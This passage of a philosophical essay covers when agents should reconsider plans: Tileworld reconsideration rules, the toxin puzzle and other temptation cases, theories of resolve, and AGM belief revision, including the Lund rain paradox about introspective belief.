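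When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than both other agents at every rate of change. As planning became slower, its effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's, but it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it was still the better agent, which is fair if fewer moves are better, although their measure of effectiveness does not count moves. They also told the agent how often holes appear and disappear, and these rates never changed during a trial. People can rarely estimate so accurately how many good alternatives they have missed since they last thought about a plan.

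### Reconsidering on what is cheap to know

Cariani wants a rule that would work outside Tileworld and still take almost no computation to apply. Pollack and Ringuette's comparison of points takes little enough, but it depends on the agent wanting as many points as possible. Suppose instead that the agent wants to reach a target score quickly and needs only five more points. It is heading for a distant ten-point hole when a five-point hole appears beside it. Filling the new hole would reach the target, but the rule won't let the agent consider it unless v is below minus five.

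Reconsidering at fixed intervals is not tied to points, but Cariani finds it too crude because whether an agent should reopen a plan depends on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed. An agent that reconsiders every ten ticks of the clock will ignore a great opportunity on the second tick and reconsider on the tenth even if nothing has happened.

One could generalise the comparison of points by having the agent reconsider when a new option is sufficiently more desirable overall than the current one. Cariani points out that "sufficiently" has to be relative to some scale, just as a difference of ten degrees means little until we know whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. That problem is easy to fix, but a more serious one is that the agent seldom knows how desirable an option is overall without thinking about it. Finding out is most of the work of deliberation, so an override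 that needed this information would save very little deliberation.

Schut and Wooldridge present their rule as a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about whether to reason. They treat deliberating as one more action and compare its estimated benefit with that of carrying on. Cariani, discussing a later version of the work, doubts that the two distances estimate these benefits well. The distances leave out how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are. Leaving out the points did no harm in the experiments described above, where every hole was worth ten, but it would matter almost anywhere else. Cariani also questions whether the agent is reasoning about its reasoning at all. The agent compares two facts about its surroundings, and it is hard to see what calling this metareasoning adds. Any decision to reconsider is metareasoning in a loose sense, but in that sense the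 term doesn't explain how to make the decision.

Cariani's own proposal breaks desirability down into the features that determine it, and uses only those that the agent already knows or can estimate at very little cost. For each such feature, the agent has a threshold. It reconsiders when

d(new option) − d(current intention) > the threshold for d

for at least one feature d. In Tileworld, points might be one feature and closeness another. The eight-point hole in the earlier example did not offer enough extra points, but it was two steps closer than the hole the agent was heading for. With a threshold of one step for closeness, the agent would now consider it. Pollack and Ringuette's rule becomes the special case in which points are the only feature that counts.

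An agent compares a new option only with its existing intention on the same question. If it has already decided which hole to fill, for example, it compares a new hole with that one, not with its plan to refuel. If it has not yet settled the question, it has no intention to reopen, and Cariani leaves the choice to ordinary planning.

Agents need not deliberate in terms of these features. Cariani suggests that an agent might deliberate with its full set of preferences and use a rough model of them for the override. The idea comes from research on explaining machine-learning systems, in which a simpler algorithm approximates the factors behind another algorithm's outputs. Cariani thinks if this turns out to be the best design for artificial planners, it is probably a good model of human planners too.

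The proposal requires less computation than a comparison of overall desirability and is more general than a comparison of points, but Cariani has not tested it in simulations and calls for others to do so. It could interrupt an agent for an option that is far better in one respect but very poor in every other, such as a hole worth many points on the far side of the grid. The more features the agent tracks, the more often this will happen. The proposal could also miss an option that is slightly better in every respect but never crosses a threshold. These mistakes don't refute the proposal, since any override that requires little computation will make some. But their frequency depends on the thresholds, and Cariani does not explain how an agent should set them.

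Ana's resolution is a harder case. The importance of the bid is easy to see, so under Cariani's rule it could be enough to reopen the question, even if everything else counted against accepting. But she made the resolution to protect herself from requests that look compelling late at night, many of which will look that way because of one obvious feature. She could set a higher threshold for urgency than for, say, danger to somebody's health, but she would have to know in advance which considerations tend to mislead her.

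## Keeping a commitment that present reasons oppose

A higher threshold would not help Ana tonight, because she has already reopened the question and the reasons she can see favour accepting. She might have expected this when she made her resolution, since people often know in advance that a plan will look bad when the time comes to carry it out. It is unclear whether they can sensibly make such a plan, or should stick to it if they do. Philosophers have mostly discussed the problem through two cases, a thought experiment about a toxic drink and an ordinary temptation.

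### The toxin and the second beer

In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

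She would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars, so this looks like easy money. But if her plan is to intend tonight and change her mind tomorrow, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin. The contract also forbids her to give herself some further reason to drink, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill her if she refuses. Hypnosis and forgetting the terms are out too. The argument that she cannot rationally earn the money goes like this:

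1. She will earn the money only if she intends at midnight to drink the toxin.
2. By the afternoon, drinking will make no difference to whether she has the money, so she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
3. She will deliberate again before drinking and, being rational, will follow her reasons and leave the toxin alone.
4. She can foresee this at midnight, so she believes that she will not drink.
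5. She cannot rationally intend to do something that she believes she will not do.
6. Therefore, she cannot rationally form the intention, and will not earn the money.

The fifth premise is a version of what Bratman calls the linking principle. Kavka reaches the same conclusion without it. On his view, intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so someone with no reason to drink can't form the intention to drink, however many reasons they have to *intend* to. Similarly, nobody can come to believe that the moon is made of cheese just because somebody offers to pay them for it. Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers usually agree that the puzzle reveals some constraint on forming intentions but disagree about what it is. If people are merely unable to form this intention, someone who managed it would not necessarily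 be irrational.

Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* compares the toxin puzzle with a more familiar problem, which Alberts describes in *Bratman on Intending*. A woman likes fine beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer, she prefers a second beer to the book, and after dinner she prefers the book again. She knows this happens every evening.

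Neither woman learns anything unexpected between making her plan and carrying it out. But the diner's preference changes only for the length of a meal, whereas the woman with the million dollars will never wish she had drunk the toxin.

A *sophisticated* planner adopts only plans that she will still prefer when the time comes to act. She accepts the argument above and goes without the million. She also cannot plan to drink just one beer unless she makes sure that there is only one in the house. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, complains that the standard theory of rational choice makes people settle for second best in this way. McClennen proposes instead the *resolute* chooser, who carries out a plan if it was the best one to adopt and she has since learned nothing unforeseen and kept the same basic values.

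Others look for something in between. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, would have people carry out a plan only if they expect to be better off than if they had never adopted it. Bratman's no-regret condition asks whether they will later be glad if they stick to the plan and sorry if they don't. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks that they should first change what they want. Applied to the two cases, the approaches give these results:

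| Approach | The toxin | The second beer |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated planner | Cannot form the intention, so earns nothing | Cannot plan on one beer, so has two |
| McClennen's resolute chooser | Earns the money and drinks the toxin | Has one beer |
| Gauthier's test | Earns the money and drinks the toxin | Has one beer if her lasting preferences are the measure, two if her preferences at dinner are |
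| Bratman's no-regret condition | Would not drink, and so cannot form the intention if she foresees this | Has one beer |
| MacIntosh's change of aims | Comes to want to drink, earns the money and drinks | Has one beer, if her new aim survives the first |

### Whether it could be rational to drink

A defender of the sophisticated planner could say that certain opportunities are closed to rational people, as a high shelf is out of reach for a short person. Gauthier replies that being rational does not limit what people can do the way height does. A rational person can drink the toxin, and would if she had sufficient reason. So if acting on her reasons predictably makes her life go worse, Gauthier suspects that we have misidentified her reasons.

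Suppose the billionaire would also accept an arrangement in which the agent spends the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. Gauthier thinks that a bad night followed by a day's illness would be well worth a million dollars. If so, it must be even better for her to make up her mind to drink and then sleep in her own bed. Gauthier's opponent can agree with all of this and still say that drinking is irrational once the money is in the bank, and that this is a case where being irrational is profitable.

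Gauthier and his opponent disagree about whether actions are like beliefs. A false belief might make someone's life go better, but the benefit doesn't make the belief rational, because the standard for beliefs is truth. Gauthier's opponent thinks that each action similarly has a standard, which is how well things will go from then on. Gauthier denies that there is any such standard for single actions. He thinks we should assess a person's way of deliberating, including the opportunities it opens up, and that an action is rational if the best way of deliberating would select it. Gauthier admits that his opponent's position is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating even though another account is available.

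Suppose the million is worth 100 to the planner and the day's illness is worth −1. Carrying out the plan gives her 99, and never having adopted it would have given her 0, so by Gauthier's test she should drink. Keeping the money without drinking would give her 100, but she could not have planned this from the start, because she could not have intended to drink while planning not to.

Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with having made none at all, rather than with having made the best one. He imagines someone who offers $100 for an object the owner would have sold for $50. The buyer could have done better, but is still better off than with no deal, so should pay. If buyers thought it rational to back out whenever they realised they had offered too much, nobody would trade with them. By contrast, suppose someone promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that they need the day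 to prepare for an important interview. They would have been better off promising nothing, and if the friend would hardly mind, Gauthier thinks it rational to break the promise.

The test can prevent beneficial agreements when the outcome depends on luck. Gauthier describes two farmers, one of whom needs help with the harvest now and could return it in a fortnight. Returning the help will leave the first farmer with 8 if luck is good (probability 0.8) and with 0 otherwise. That averages 6.4, which is better than the 5 the farmer would get without a deal. But if luck is bad, keeping the promise leaves the farmer with 0 instead of 5, so it fails the test. The farmer can therefore sincerely promise only to help *if* luck is good. This promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who would get 9 without a deal and so refuses, although an unconditional promise would have been better for both.

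Gauthier answers by assessing general policies as well as individual commitments. A policy of keeping risky promises may benefit the agent overall even if keeping one of them turns out badly. Gauthier earlier held the stronger view that it is rational to carry out any intention that was worth forming. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, applies that view to a man on a desert island who avoids becoming a bully's slave by making himself disposed to ignore threats. In a momentary lapse, the bully then threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the man to ignore this threat and die, but he later gave up the view.

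### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh doubts that Gauthier's test would lead anyone to keep a commitment. MacIntosh's examples are nuclear deterrence and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. The objection also applies to the toxin case. At midnight, intending to drink the toxin best serves the planner's aims, but after ten in the morning, intending to pour it down the sink serves them better. If she should have whichever intentions best serve her aims, she should then switch. Gauthier would say that her commitment excludes the switch. But her aims haven't changed, and MacIntosh sees no reason why she should stop basing her intentions on them once she has been paid.

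MacIntosh would therefore change the agents' aims. In the prisoner's dilemma, people have to come to care more about keeping promises than about how long they spend in jail. In the toxin case, the planner has to come to care more about doing what she has resolved to do than about a day's illness. Kavka concedes that a promise to oneself could help people who take pride in never releasing themselves from one, but stipulates that the planner isn't such a person. On MacIntosh's view, it would be rational for her to become one before midnight. She would then have a reason to drink the toxin and no incentive to change back, because by her new standards breaking her word would be a loss.

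Many philosophers would call changing one's aims in this way bad faith, but MacIntosh argues that forbidding it leads to contradictions. People may also be unable to do it. Kavka thinks intentions are only partly under voluntary control, and changing what one cares about by midnight seems no easier. The diner's first beer changes what she wants, and it could change her new aim as well.

### Regret

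Bratman's condition leads to the action many people would consider right in both cases. The diner will be sorry if she has the second beer and glad if she doesn't. The woman with the million dollars won't be sorry if she pours the toxin away, so she has no reason to stick to a plan to drink it.

Alberts reads Bratman as saying that a rational planner would form the intention on Monday, take the money and then drop the intention on Wednesday. Alberts objects that nobody can intend to do something while knowing that they won't. This is a good objection to that view, but Bratman need not hold the view. If a planner foresees that the no-regret condition will release her from drinking, she will not believe that she will drink, so by the linking principle she cannot rationally form the intention. Both she and the sophisticated planner lose the million, but only she gets to read her book.

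It is less clear why tomorrow's regret should matter to someone who currently prefers the beer. Bratman returned to the question in *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), arguing that anticipated regret can help make it rational to stick with an intention even when one's present evaluation has shifted. In *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton suggests that regret is a sign of a mistake and not what makes something a mistake. This seems right, since a nervous flyer may know that she will spend the whole flight regretting that she boarded, but that is a poor reason to stay at home. Bratman's condition concerns regret at an "appropriate" later time, which presumably excludes the flight, but then something besides regret has to determine which times are appropriate.

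The condition does not clearly support Ana's resolution, because it gives her no reason to refuse if she expects to be glad next week that she helped with the bid.

### Not thinking again

Premise 3 of the toxin argument assumes that the planner will deliberate again. Holton questions whether she has to. On Holton's view, people with strong wills typically keep a resolution by not reconsidering it, rather than by weighing it against the temptation and finding the resolution weightier.

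According to the summary of *Rational Resolve* in Holton's *Bibliography*, people who face temptation revise their beliefs as well as their desires, in ways that are not necessarily irrational. Holton argues that a resolute person who resists need not be acting against what she now thinks best, because she hasn't yet changed her mind. She is only disposed to judge that a second beer would be best, and would do so if she thought about it. As long as she doesn't reconsider what to do or what it would be best to do, she never forms the judgement that her action would contradict.

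Holton distinguishes two versions of the linking principle. The strong version forbids people from forming an intention that they believe they would rationally revise if they reconsidered it. The weak version forbids only intentions that they believe they should reconsider and revise.

Holton's counterexample to the strong version involves an officer defending a ship. The instruments show an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The officer could work out the exact position and fire one missile, but expects further attacks that will need attention, so plans to fire a barrage across the whole arc. If the officer reconsidered when the time came, it would be rational to calculate the position and save some missiles. The plan is still sensible, because its purpose is to avoid spending time on the calculation.

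If only the weak version is true, someone who could rely on herself not to reconsider might rationally intend to drink the toxin. Holton allows that people may not be psychologically capable of this. But if such offers were common, parents would presumably teach their children to do it, just as they teach them not to reconsider what to do once they have promised. The ship example does not support this conclusion by itself, because the officer has better things to do than reconsider, whereas the woman offered the toxin has time to do so, and a moment's thought would save her a day of illness. The case for drinking therefore has to rest on the benefits of being the kind of person who doesn't reconsider.

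Holton doesn't recommend keeping every resolution. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield, 2010) quotes his provisional rules. Under these rules, it is rational to tend not to reconsider a resolution when facing the temptations it was meant to overcome, or when one's judgement will be worse than it was when one made the resolution. It is rational to tend to reconsider if the reasons for the resolution no longer hold, if circumstances are importantly different from what one expected, or if one made an important mistake in the original reasoning. The diner's fondness for a second beer is the temptation she planned for, but she would have a reason to reconsider if a friend phoned to say that the last fifty pages of the book were missing.

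Holton is to some extent telling people to ignore reasons, which is an obvious objection to his view. But the diner took the attractions of a second beer into account before dinner, and she gains little by considering them again in a worse state. Holton also avoids the bootstrapping problem, because he does not treat the resolution as an extra reason for having only one beer. The objection is stronger when a temptation brings real information. Holton accepts that it often does, and that the rules for and against reconsidering can then apply at once. People have to learn from experience which to favour, and those prone to self-deception should lean towards not reconsidering.

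*Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality* raises a related difficulty. If the standard of rationality is what a person prefers when she chooses, then the diner ought to have the second beer, whatever the advantages of a habit of refusing. The paper argues that if we give up this standard, arguments like Holton's either still fail or become redundant. If the standard were her lasting preferences, for example, stopping at one beer would be rational anyway, and she wouldn't need an argument about resolutions to show it. But she might well still need the resolution, since at dinner she is badly placed to see what her lasting preferences favour.

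It is also unclear whether resolutions work as Holton describes. Some philosophers think a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let contrary inclinations deflect the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) asks why the second intention should survive any better than the first, since temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

Even if Holton's account is correct, it gives little help to people who have already reconsidered. Holton says that it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, conclude that one should revise it, and then not revise it. A moment's wavering doesn't oblige people to give in, because Holton thinks reconsideration involves more than noticing how good the beer looks. But Ana went through the merits of the bid and reached a conclusion, so she can't now keep her resolution by declining to think about it. She could still set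 her conclusion aside because she is too tired to trust it, but she would have to judge how well she reasoned while she was just as tired.

### Resolve as a capacity

Cohen and Handfield agree with Holton about how people keep resolutions but disagree about why doing so is rational. They think acting rationally requires three capacities: evaluation, which is judging what is best on the available evidence; decision, which is forming an intention to do it; and resolve. They first describe resolve as the capacity to maintain an intention, then broaden it to the capacity to stop or suppress deliberation, since someone who dithers endlessly may need it to form an intention at all. In one example, a diner who has trouble choosing orders the salmon and then sees other appealing dishes go past. Each one may give the diner a fresh reason to call the waiter back, so judging well won't help the diner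 keep to the order.

Cohen and Handfield's main evidence that resolve is a separate capacity is a case adapted from Frank Jackson. Rosemary is pregnant and judges, because of her religious and moral convictions, that she should not have an abortion. She still decides to have one, but at the clinic she loses her nerve, mostly from fear of pain, and leaves. She therefore does what she judged best. Cohen and Handfield still consider her weak-willed, because her judgement played no part in her change of mind. In their view, she first failed to decide in line with her judgement and then failed to stand by her decision, and the second failure happened to cancel out the first.

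Cohen and Handfield think that Holton's rules would make it too easy for Rosemary to be rational, because she seems to satisfy them whether or not she reconsiders. She is in a worse position to judge at the clinic than she was at home, so not reconsidering would be acting on a beneficial tendency. But she has also learned that she fears pain more than she realised, so reconsidering would be too. They argue that more detailed rules would not help, because in the end these would just require people to do whatever benefits them on each occasion. They also extend Smart's complaint about rule-worship to habits.

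They suggest instead that resolve is part of what it takes to be an agent, whether or not it benefits the agent. They quote the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from the Underground*, who finds a further question behind every reason and boasts that he has never been able to begin or finish anything. Even if this did him no harm, they suggest, his reasoning would no longer be connected to what he does. They say they are not confident that they can defend such an account conclusively.

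They think that whether people should be resolute depends on why their judgement has changed. Someone who resolves to start jogging tomorrow may find the next day that the day after would do just as well. Only the date has changed, so the person needs resolve. People also need resolve when their reasons don't favour any option, as when a jogger has to pick four days of the week and no day is better than another. But if the jogger discovers that the health benefits of running are greatly exaggerated, the reasons have changed, and it is normally right to think again. Even then, a lazy jogger who uses the discovery as an excuse may be weak-willed.

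Cohen and Handfield judge where resolve is appropriate by what benefits a typical person, not the particular individual. On their account, someone who benefits from constantly changing plans because of unusual circumstances is still irresolute. This standard stops people from excusing each lapse by pointing to its good results, but it reintroduces benefit into an account that was supposed to avoid it. It is also hard to see why someone in such unusual circumstances should care what would benefit a typical person.

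Ana's change of mind does not fit neatly into either of the jogger's situations. The bid seems important partly because it is ten at night and her colleague is waiting, and resolve is meant to withstand that kind of pressure. But she may also have overlooked debts like the one she owes her colleague when she made the commitment. She would have to go through the reasons again to find out how much of her new judgement comes from the favour and how much from the late hour.

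## Revising beliefs when some of them are about one's own beliefs

Before Ana thought about the bid, she had no opinion about whether it justified an exception to her resolution, and she knew she had none. Now she believes it does. Her new belief does not contradict the old belief that she has no opinion, because the bid could justify an exception whatever she thinks. But she would be very confused if she held both beliefs. The standard theory of how people should change their beliefs implies that she should keep both.

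### The AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published this theory, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes all their logical consequences. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so Isaac Levi treats K as what a person is committed to believing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

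The theory covers three kinds of change:

- In expansion, a person adds a sentence p and removes nothing. The result, K + p, contains everything that follows from p and the old beliefs together.
- In contraction, a person stops believing p and gives up enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. The result is K ÷ p.
- In revision, a person adds p and gives up whatever they must to remain consistent. The result is K ∗ p.

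Revision combines the other two operations, according to a formula known as the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise by p, people first stop believing that p is false, if they did believe this, and then add p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). They are therefore also committed to believing that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it (p ↔ q). Then they learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Before adding ¬p, they have to contract by p, which means also giving up q or p ↔ q, because the two together imply p. Abe, who has perhaps heard Ms Smith promise her vote, keeps q, so after adding ¬p he still believes that she will vote for the subsidy. Bob, who thinks that she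 always follows her party, keeps p ↔ q and so comes to believe that she will not.

Abe and Bob started with the same beliefs, learned the same thing and remained consistent, so consistency does not determine which of them is right. Ana had the same difficulty choosing between her resolution and her judgement. AGM deals with this by adding an ordering of beliefs, called epistemic entrenchment, and having people give up the least entrenched first. According to Lindström and Rabinowicz's *DDL Unlimited*, one belief is less entrenched than another if someone who had to stop believing that both are true should be readier to give up the first. For Abe, q is more entrenched than p ↔ q, and for Bob it is the other way round.

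Gärdenfors suggested that beliefs with more explanatory power should be more entrenched, so that people give up a single observation before a law of nature. The ordering must also meet formal conditions. For example, if one belief implies another, the implied belief must be at least as entrenched, because nobody can consistently give it up and keep the belief that implies it. But many different orderings satisfy these conditions, including both Abe's and Bob's.

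Three of the theory's rules matter most for beliefs about oneself:

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | After learning p, a person believes p | p ∈ K ∗ p |
| Preservation | If p is consistent with a person's beliefs, they keep all of those beliefs when they learn p | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ p |
| Consistency | Learning something consistent leaves a person with consistent beliefs | If p is consistent, then K ∗ p is consistent |

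Preservation did not apply to Abe and Bob, because the news contradicted one of their beliefs. If they had learned only that the vote was on Thursday, they would have added this and kept everything else. Preservation reflects AGM's general conservative principle that people should not give up beliefs unnecessarily.

Success is the most controversial of the basic rules, since people sometimes hear things too implausible to accept. Some logicians have therefore developed versions of the theory without this rule. In Makinson's "screened revision", for instance, a person has a set of core beliefs and rejects any news that conflicts with them. AGM itself applies only once someone has decided to accept the news.

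### Revising beliefs and intentions together

Intentions also have to fit with beliefs, and changing one can require changing the other. Yoav Shoham proposed extending AGM with a second database, so that a planning program would store its beliefs in one and its intentions in the other and keep the two consistent with each other. (Shoham later used these ideas in a calendar app, Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.) van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)*, list Shoham's three conditions:

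1. If an agent intends to do one thing straight after another, the first must not have effects that make the second impossible.
2. An agent that intends to do something must not believe that the preconditions for doing it are false.
3. An agent that intends to do something must believe that it will have its expected effects.

The second condition is weaker than the third. An agent that intends to cook dinner for friends has to believe that there will be a dinner. It doesn't have to believe that the friends are coming, as long as it doesn't believe that they aren't. Shoham thought this optimism suited planners, who often adopt a plan before they know that everything it depends on will be in place.

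van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, develop the proposal with the example of Bobby, a household robot. Bobby wants to buy groceries in the morning and cleaning equipment in the afternoon, but believes that it can afford only one of them. This is a "strong" belief, meaning that it does not depend on what Bobby intends. If Bobby decides to buy the groceries, it also acquires "weak" beliefs that do depend on its intentions, such as the belief that it will be able to cook later. Suppose Bobby then learns that it has no money at all. It has to drop the intention to buy groceries, then the belief that it will be able to cook, and then any plans it based on that belief.

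On this account, an agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent if it believes it is possible to carry out all of its intentions together. Van Zee and Doder describe an agent that intends to go to a workshop and then a conference but can pay for only one. An earlier condition, proposed by Icard and colleagues, required only that each intended action be possible in some future. The agent would satisfy that condition, because it can attend the workshop in one future and the conference in another.

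When Bobby adopts a new intention, it can make room by dropping old intentions but not by revising its strong beliefs. For example, it can plan to buy the cleaning equipment if it gives up the groceries, but it can't make both affordable by deciding to believe that it has more money. This seems right, but coherence is not always enough for a sensible plan. As van Zee and colleagues point out, Bobby may be able to buy both if it robs a bank in between. The two intentions are then coherent, and if there is no other way to buy both, they imply that Bobby will rob a bank.

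The framework fits Ana less well because, in it, agents believe they will do whatever they intend to do. On this assumption, if Ana decides to accept but still predicts from her record that she will refuse, her beliefs about what will happen are inconsistent. The framework therefore excludes without argument the option of tolerating a conflict between a decision and a prediction.

### The paradox of the rain in Lund

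AGM was designed for beliefs about a world that stays the same while a person learns about it, such as Abe and Bob's beliefs about politics or Bobby's beliefs about money and food. In *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (1997), Lindström and Rabinowicz found that when K also contains beliefs about what the person believes, AGM's rules lead to a contradiction in an ordinary case.

Suppose Ana has no opinion about whether it is raining in Lund, and knows she has none. Someone then tells her it is raining there. Let r stand for "it is raining in Lund" and Br for "I believe it is raining in Lund".

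1. Ana believes neither r nor ¬r, so neither is in K.
2. She believes that she does not believe r, so ¬Br is in K.
3. She learns r. Since ¬r is not in K, the news is consistent with her beliefs, and by Preservation she keeps all of them. So ¬Br is in K ∗ r.
4. By Success, r is in K ∗ r.
5. She therefore believes "it is raining in Lund, and I do not believe that it is".
6. Suppose that she also satisfies positive introspection, which means that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. Then Br is in K ∗ r as well.
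7. K ∗ r now contains both Br and ¬Br. Ana's beliefs are inconsistent, although r is consistent, so she violates Consistency.

The sentence in step 5 is a Moore sentence, which can be true but is absurd to assert. Levi and André Fuhrmann had already discovered closely related problems in the late 1980s.

*Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change* (Enqvist and Olsson, 2013) gives the everyday example of tossing a coin and not looking at it. You have no opinion about whether it landed heads, and you know that you have none. Then you look and see that it did. By the same reasoning, you should now believe that it landed heads and that you do not believe it did. The problem arises whenever people learn something they knew they had no opinion about, which presumably happens every time they look something up.

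### Why Preservation has to go

One might solve the problem by rejecting positive introspection, since people surely don't have a belief about every one of their beliefs. Lindström and Rabinowicz reject it as a general requirement, but for a different reason. Suppose someone believes p and has good reason to stop believing *that they believe* p. Under positive introspection, they could drop the second belief only by giving up the first as well, which seems wrong. For example, a person might become unsure whether they believe that a friend is honest, while still believing that the friend is honest.

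But rejecting introspection only removes steps 6 and 7. At step 5, Ana already believes that it is raining and that she does not believe it is. The second belief is false, and she became wrong about herself just by learning a fact about the weather. Rejecting Success would be even stranger, because Ana would then have to remain without an opinion after a reliable person told her it was raining.

Lindström and Rabinowicz conclude that the remaining principle, Preservation, does not hold for beliefs about one's own beliefs. Ana's belief that she had no opinion about rain in Lund became false when she accepted the news, even though the news is consistent with that belief, since it can rain in Lund without Ana having an opinion about it. So people sometimes have to give up beliefs about themselves even when what they learn is consistent with everything they believed.

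The distinction between revision and updating helps to explain why Preservation fails here. Logicians use "revision" for learning more about a world that has not changed and "updating" for learning that the world has changed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If they learn that there is a book, they should conclude that there is no magazine. If they learn instead that somebody has *since* put a book on the table, they should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along. AGM's rules are designed only for revision. When Ana learns about the rain, she learns about weather that was already there, but she also changes one of the things she has beliefs about, her own mind.

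The simplest repair is to restrict Preservation to beliefs about the outside world. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this Weak Preservation. When Ana learned about the rain, the rule would still require her to keep her beliefs about the climate of Sweden, but not her belief that she has no opinion. This blocks the paradox, but it also means the rule no longer covers any of her other beliefs about her own beliefs. For example, she believes that she believes the earth is round, and news about rain is no reason to give that up. A complete theory would explain which of these beliefs she should keep.

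Something similar happens with conditional beliefs. According to the Ramsey test, someone believes "if p, then q" if and only if they would believe q after revising their beliefs by p. Suppose Ana believes that if the office lights are off, her colleague has gone home. She then learns that this colleague likes to work in the dark, which is consistent with everything she believed. She should now give up the conditional, but Preservation requires her to keep it. Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test is incompatible with a set of plausible rules for revision, and Lindström and Rabinowicz again conclude that Preservation is the rule to give up. The cases are similar because, on the Ramsey test, a conditional belief reflects how a person is disposed to change their mind, and learning something can alter that disposition.

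### Cautious expansion

Lindström and Rabinowicz's first proposal for a better rule adds a step to the Levi identity. Normally, if Ana does not already believe ¬r, she can just add r to her beliefs. Under "cautious expansion", she first gives up the belief that she does not believe r. The complete procedure for revising by r is:

K ∗ r = ((K ÷ ¬r) ÷ ¬Br) + r

In the rain case, Ana does not need the first contraction, because she never believed that it was dry in Lund. In the second contraction, she gives up her belief that she doesn't believe it is raining. She then adds the belief that it is raining, and so ends up believing this without also believing that she doesn't.

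Ana may believe not only that she does not believe r, but also that she has this belief. Once she gives up the first belief, the second is false, but the procedure does not explicitly remove it. Lindström and Rabinowicz deal with this problem by assuming that people are never mistaken about their own beliefs. People may lack an opinion about whether they believe something, but any opinion they do have is correct. Under this assumption, Ana cannot keep the second belief after giving up the first.

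This is a strong assumption about people, who are often wrong about what they believe. Lindström and Rabinowicz admit that relying on it makes their proposal look ad hoc, and they show that it also creates a worse problem.

### Learning a Moore sentence

So far, Ana has learned only about the weather. But people also learn things about their own beliefs, often from others. Suppose that someone tells Ana, "It's raining in Lund, and you don't believe that it is." This is true when she hears it, and there is nothing odd about saying it to her. From her point of view, however, the information is a Moore sentence, r ∧ ¬Br. It leads to a contradiction even under cautious expansion:

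1. The Moore sentence is true, so it is consistent, and learning it should leave Ana with consistent beliefs.
2. By Success, she believes it after she learns it. She therefore believes r, and she also believes that she does not believe r.
3. By assumption, someone with consistent beliefs is never mistaken about what they believe. So Ana does not believe r.
4. Ana both believes r and does not believe r, which is impossible.

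This conclusion is worse than that of the original paradox, where Ana ended up with inconsistent beliefs. People can at least have inconsistent beliefs, but here there is no state she could end up in, so there is a truth she cannot learn.

The same contradiction arises for any truth that Ana does not believe, because somebody could tell her a true Moore sentence about it. Lindström and Rabinowicz use this to prove that the assumptions can all hold only if she already believes every truth. If her beliefs are also consistent, she believes only truths. The theory is therefore of little use as an account of learning, since it applies only to people who have nothing left to learn.

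The argument does not rely on Preservation, so giving up that rule cannot help. The problem now comes from what Ana learns, a sentence that becomes false when she believes its first half. In the original paradox, she learned a sentence about the weather, which she could believe without difficulty once she had dropped an old belief.

Krister Segerberg, who developed the formal language that Lindström and Rabinowicz use, accepted that people cannot coherently take in a Moore sentence. Enqvist and Olsson describe this solution, in which learning r means revising by "r, and I believe r". In the rain case, this longer sentence contradicts Ana's belief that she does not believe r, so Preservation does not apply and she can give up that belief without violating any rule. But if she tries to learn the Moore sentence, the longer sentence is "r, and I do not believe r, and I believe both". This contradicts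 itself, since anyone who believes both believes r. Segerberg counts the Moore sentence as a blindspot, which here means revising by it leads to inconsistent beliefs.

Enqvist and Olsson object that Segerberg gives no independent reason to define learning in this way. Someone can learn that it is raining without thinking about their own beliefs. The definition may suit people who always notice what they have come to believe, but a general theory also has to cover people who don't. A simpler objection is that if someone tells Ana that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it, she could sensibly reply, "You're right, I had no idea," and she does seem to have learned something.

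### Beliefs about before and after

Ana's reply is in the past tense, which suggests a better solution. She can believe that it is raining and that she *did not* believe it a moment ago. The paradoxes arise because the formal language uses the same symbol for her beliefs before and after she heard the news.

Giacomo Bonanno developed a logic for belief revision with a different symbol for belief at each time. Enqvist and Olsson use it to show how the paradox disappears. Let B₀ stand for what Ana believes before she learns about the rain and B₁ for what she believes afterwards. Preservation then gives

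B₁¬B₀r

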